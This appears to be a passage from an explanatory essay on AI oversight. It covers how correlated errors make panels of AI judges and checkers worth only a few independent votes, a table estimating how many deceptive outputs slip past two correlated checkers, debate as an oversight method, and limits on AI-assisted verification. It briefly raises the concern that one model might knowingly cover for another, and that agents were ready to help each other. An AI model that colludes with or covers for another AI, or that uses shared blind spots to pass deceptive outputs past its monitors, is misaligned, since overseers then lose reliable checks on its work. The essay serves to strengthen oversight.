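If one AI checker is unreliable, an organisation might add another. Another copy of the same model will correct random slips, but it will repeat any mistake that comes from their shared training. A model from a different company seems a better choice, though it may be more similar to the first than it appears.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines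 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

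effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Two judges would be worth 2 / 1.391, or 1.4. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The same correlation can be applied to the review queue. Suppose each checker misses 20% of deceptive outputs. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same output 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With correlated mistakes, the chance is:

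0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.3%

The table assumes that each checker also flags 5% of honest outputs, and that a flag from either one is enough.

| Checkers | Deceptive outputs caught, of 100 | Honest outputs flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 495 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 96 | 965 |
| Two, with correlated mistakes | 90 | 781 |

The second checker still catches ten more deceptive outputs, which may well be worth paying for. But it misses ten that a simple multiplication would say only four could escape. (The 0.391 comes from a different task, so the table is only an illustration.)

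Agreement among AI judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar skill would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences they judged were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

The pattern also appears on questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A reviewer would do better to look up the law when models disagree than to accept the majority answer.

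Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by the same measure. Choosing judges that differ from each other helped more. They replaced at most two members of a small panel, often swapping a strong model for a weaker but less similar one, which raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A different kind of check, such as rerunning the tests, should help even more because it doesn't repeat the mistakes a language model makes when reading a report.

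All these studies measured honest errors, so they don't show whether one model would knowingly cover for another. That is a reasonable worry, given how ready the Hugging Face agents were to help each other.

### Debate in front of a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so the judge could reach the right answer to questions it couldn't answer alone.

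Early experiments tested judges' reading comprehension on a long story that only the debaters had read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and their judges were right 84% of the time. When judges heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had no help.

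These gains are large, but the judges in Khan's experiment had more than the arguments to rely on. Software marked whether each quotation really came from the story, so the judge would know if a debater invented a passage. The honest debater also had the full text. An opponent of the payment agent would need the equivalent, the logs and the code. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

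Debate also depends on the two sides remaining opponents. Copies of one model may share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that AI judges who discuss a case may talk each other into a wrong verdict. It describes an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with doctors. Its checklist includes having people review random cases on which the judges agreed, without seeing the judges' verdict.

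### Claims with nothing to check against

Some claims can't be checked against records. If an agent reports a 90% chance that a product will launch on time, neither a log nor a late launch would prove the estimate wrong. A team could collect 100 such forecasts and see whether about 90 came true. That would measure the agent's accuracy, but it might not distinguish an agent that privately expected delays and said otherwise from one that was too optimistic.

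Asking other models adds little independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, the three models together count as about 1.2 independent votes.

Judgement calls have a similar problem. In their research on shared errors, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been unrelated. Some applicants are weaker, so the firms should agree to some extent, but a rejected applicant who tried another firm often got much the same opinion again. The same could happen to a manager who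 asks several models whether a design is safe enough.

Other work leaves plenty of records but is too large for anyone to redo. The Hugging Face investigation was like this, and the investigators could check only parts of it by hand. Reviewers can audit a random sample. The investigators tried to do this with their 100 messages, but they had to leave most of that search to AI as well.

AI judges can reduce such checking by only a limited amount. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half. A team that would otherwise verify 300 answers to measure a model's accuracy would still have to verify at least 150.
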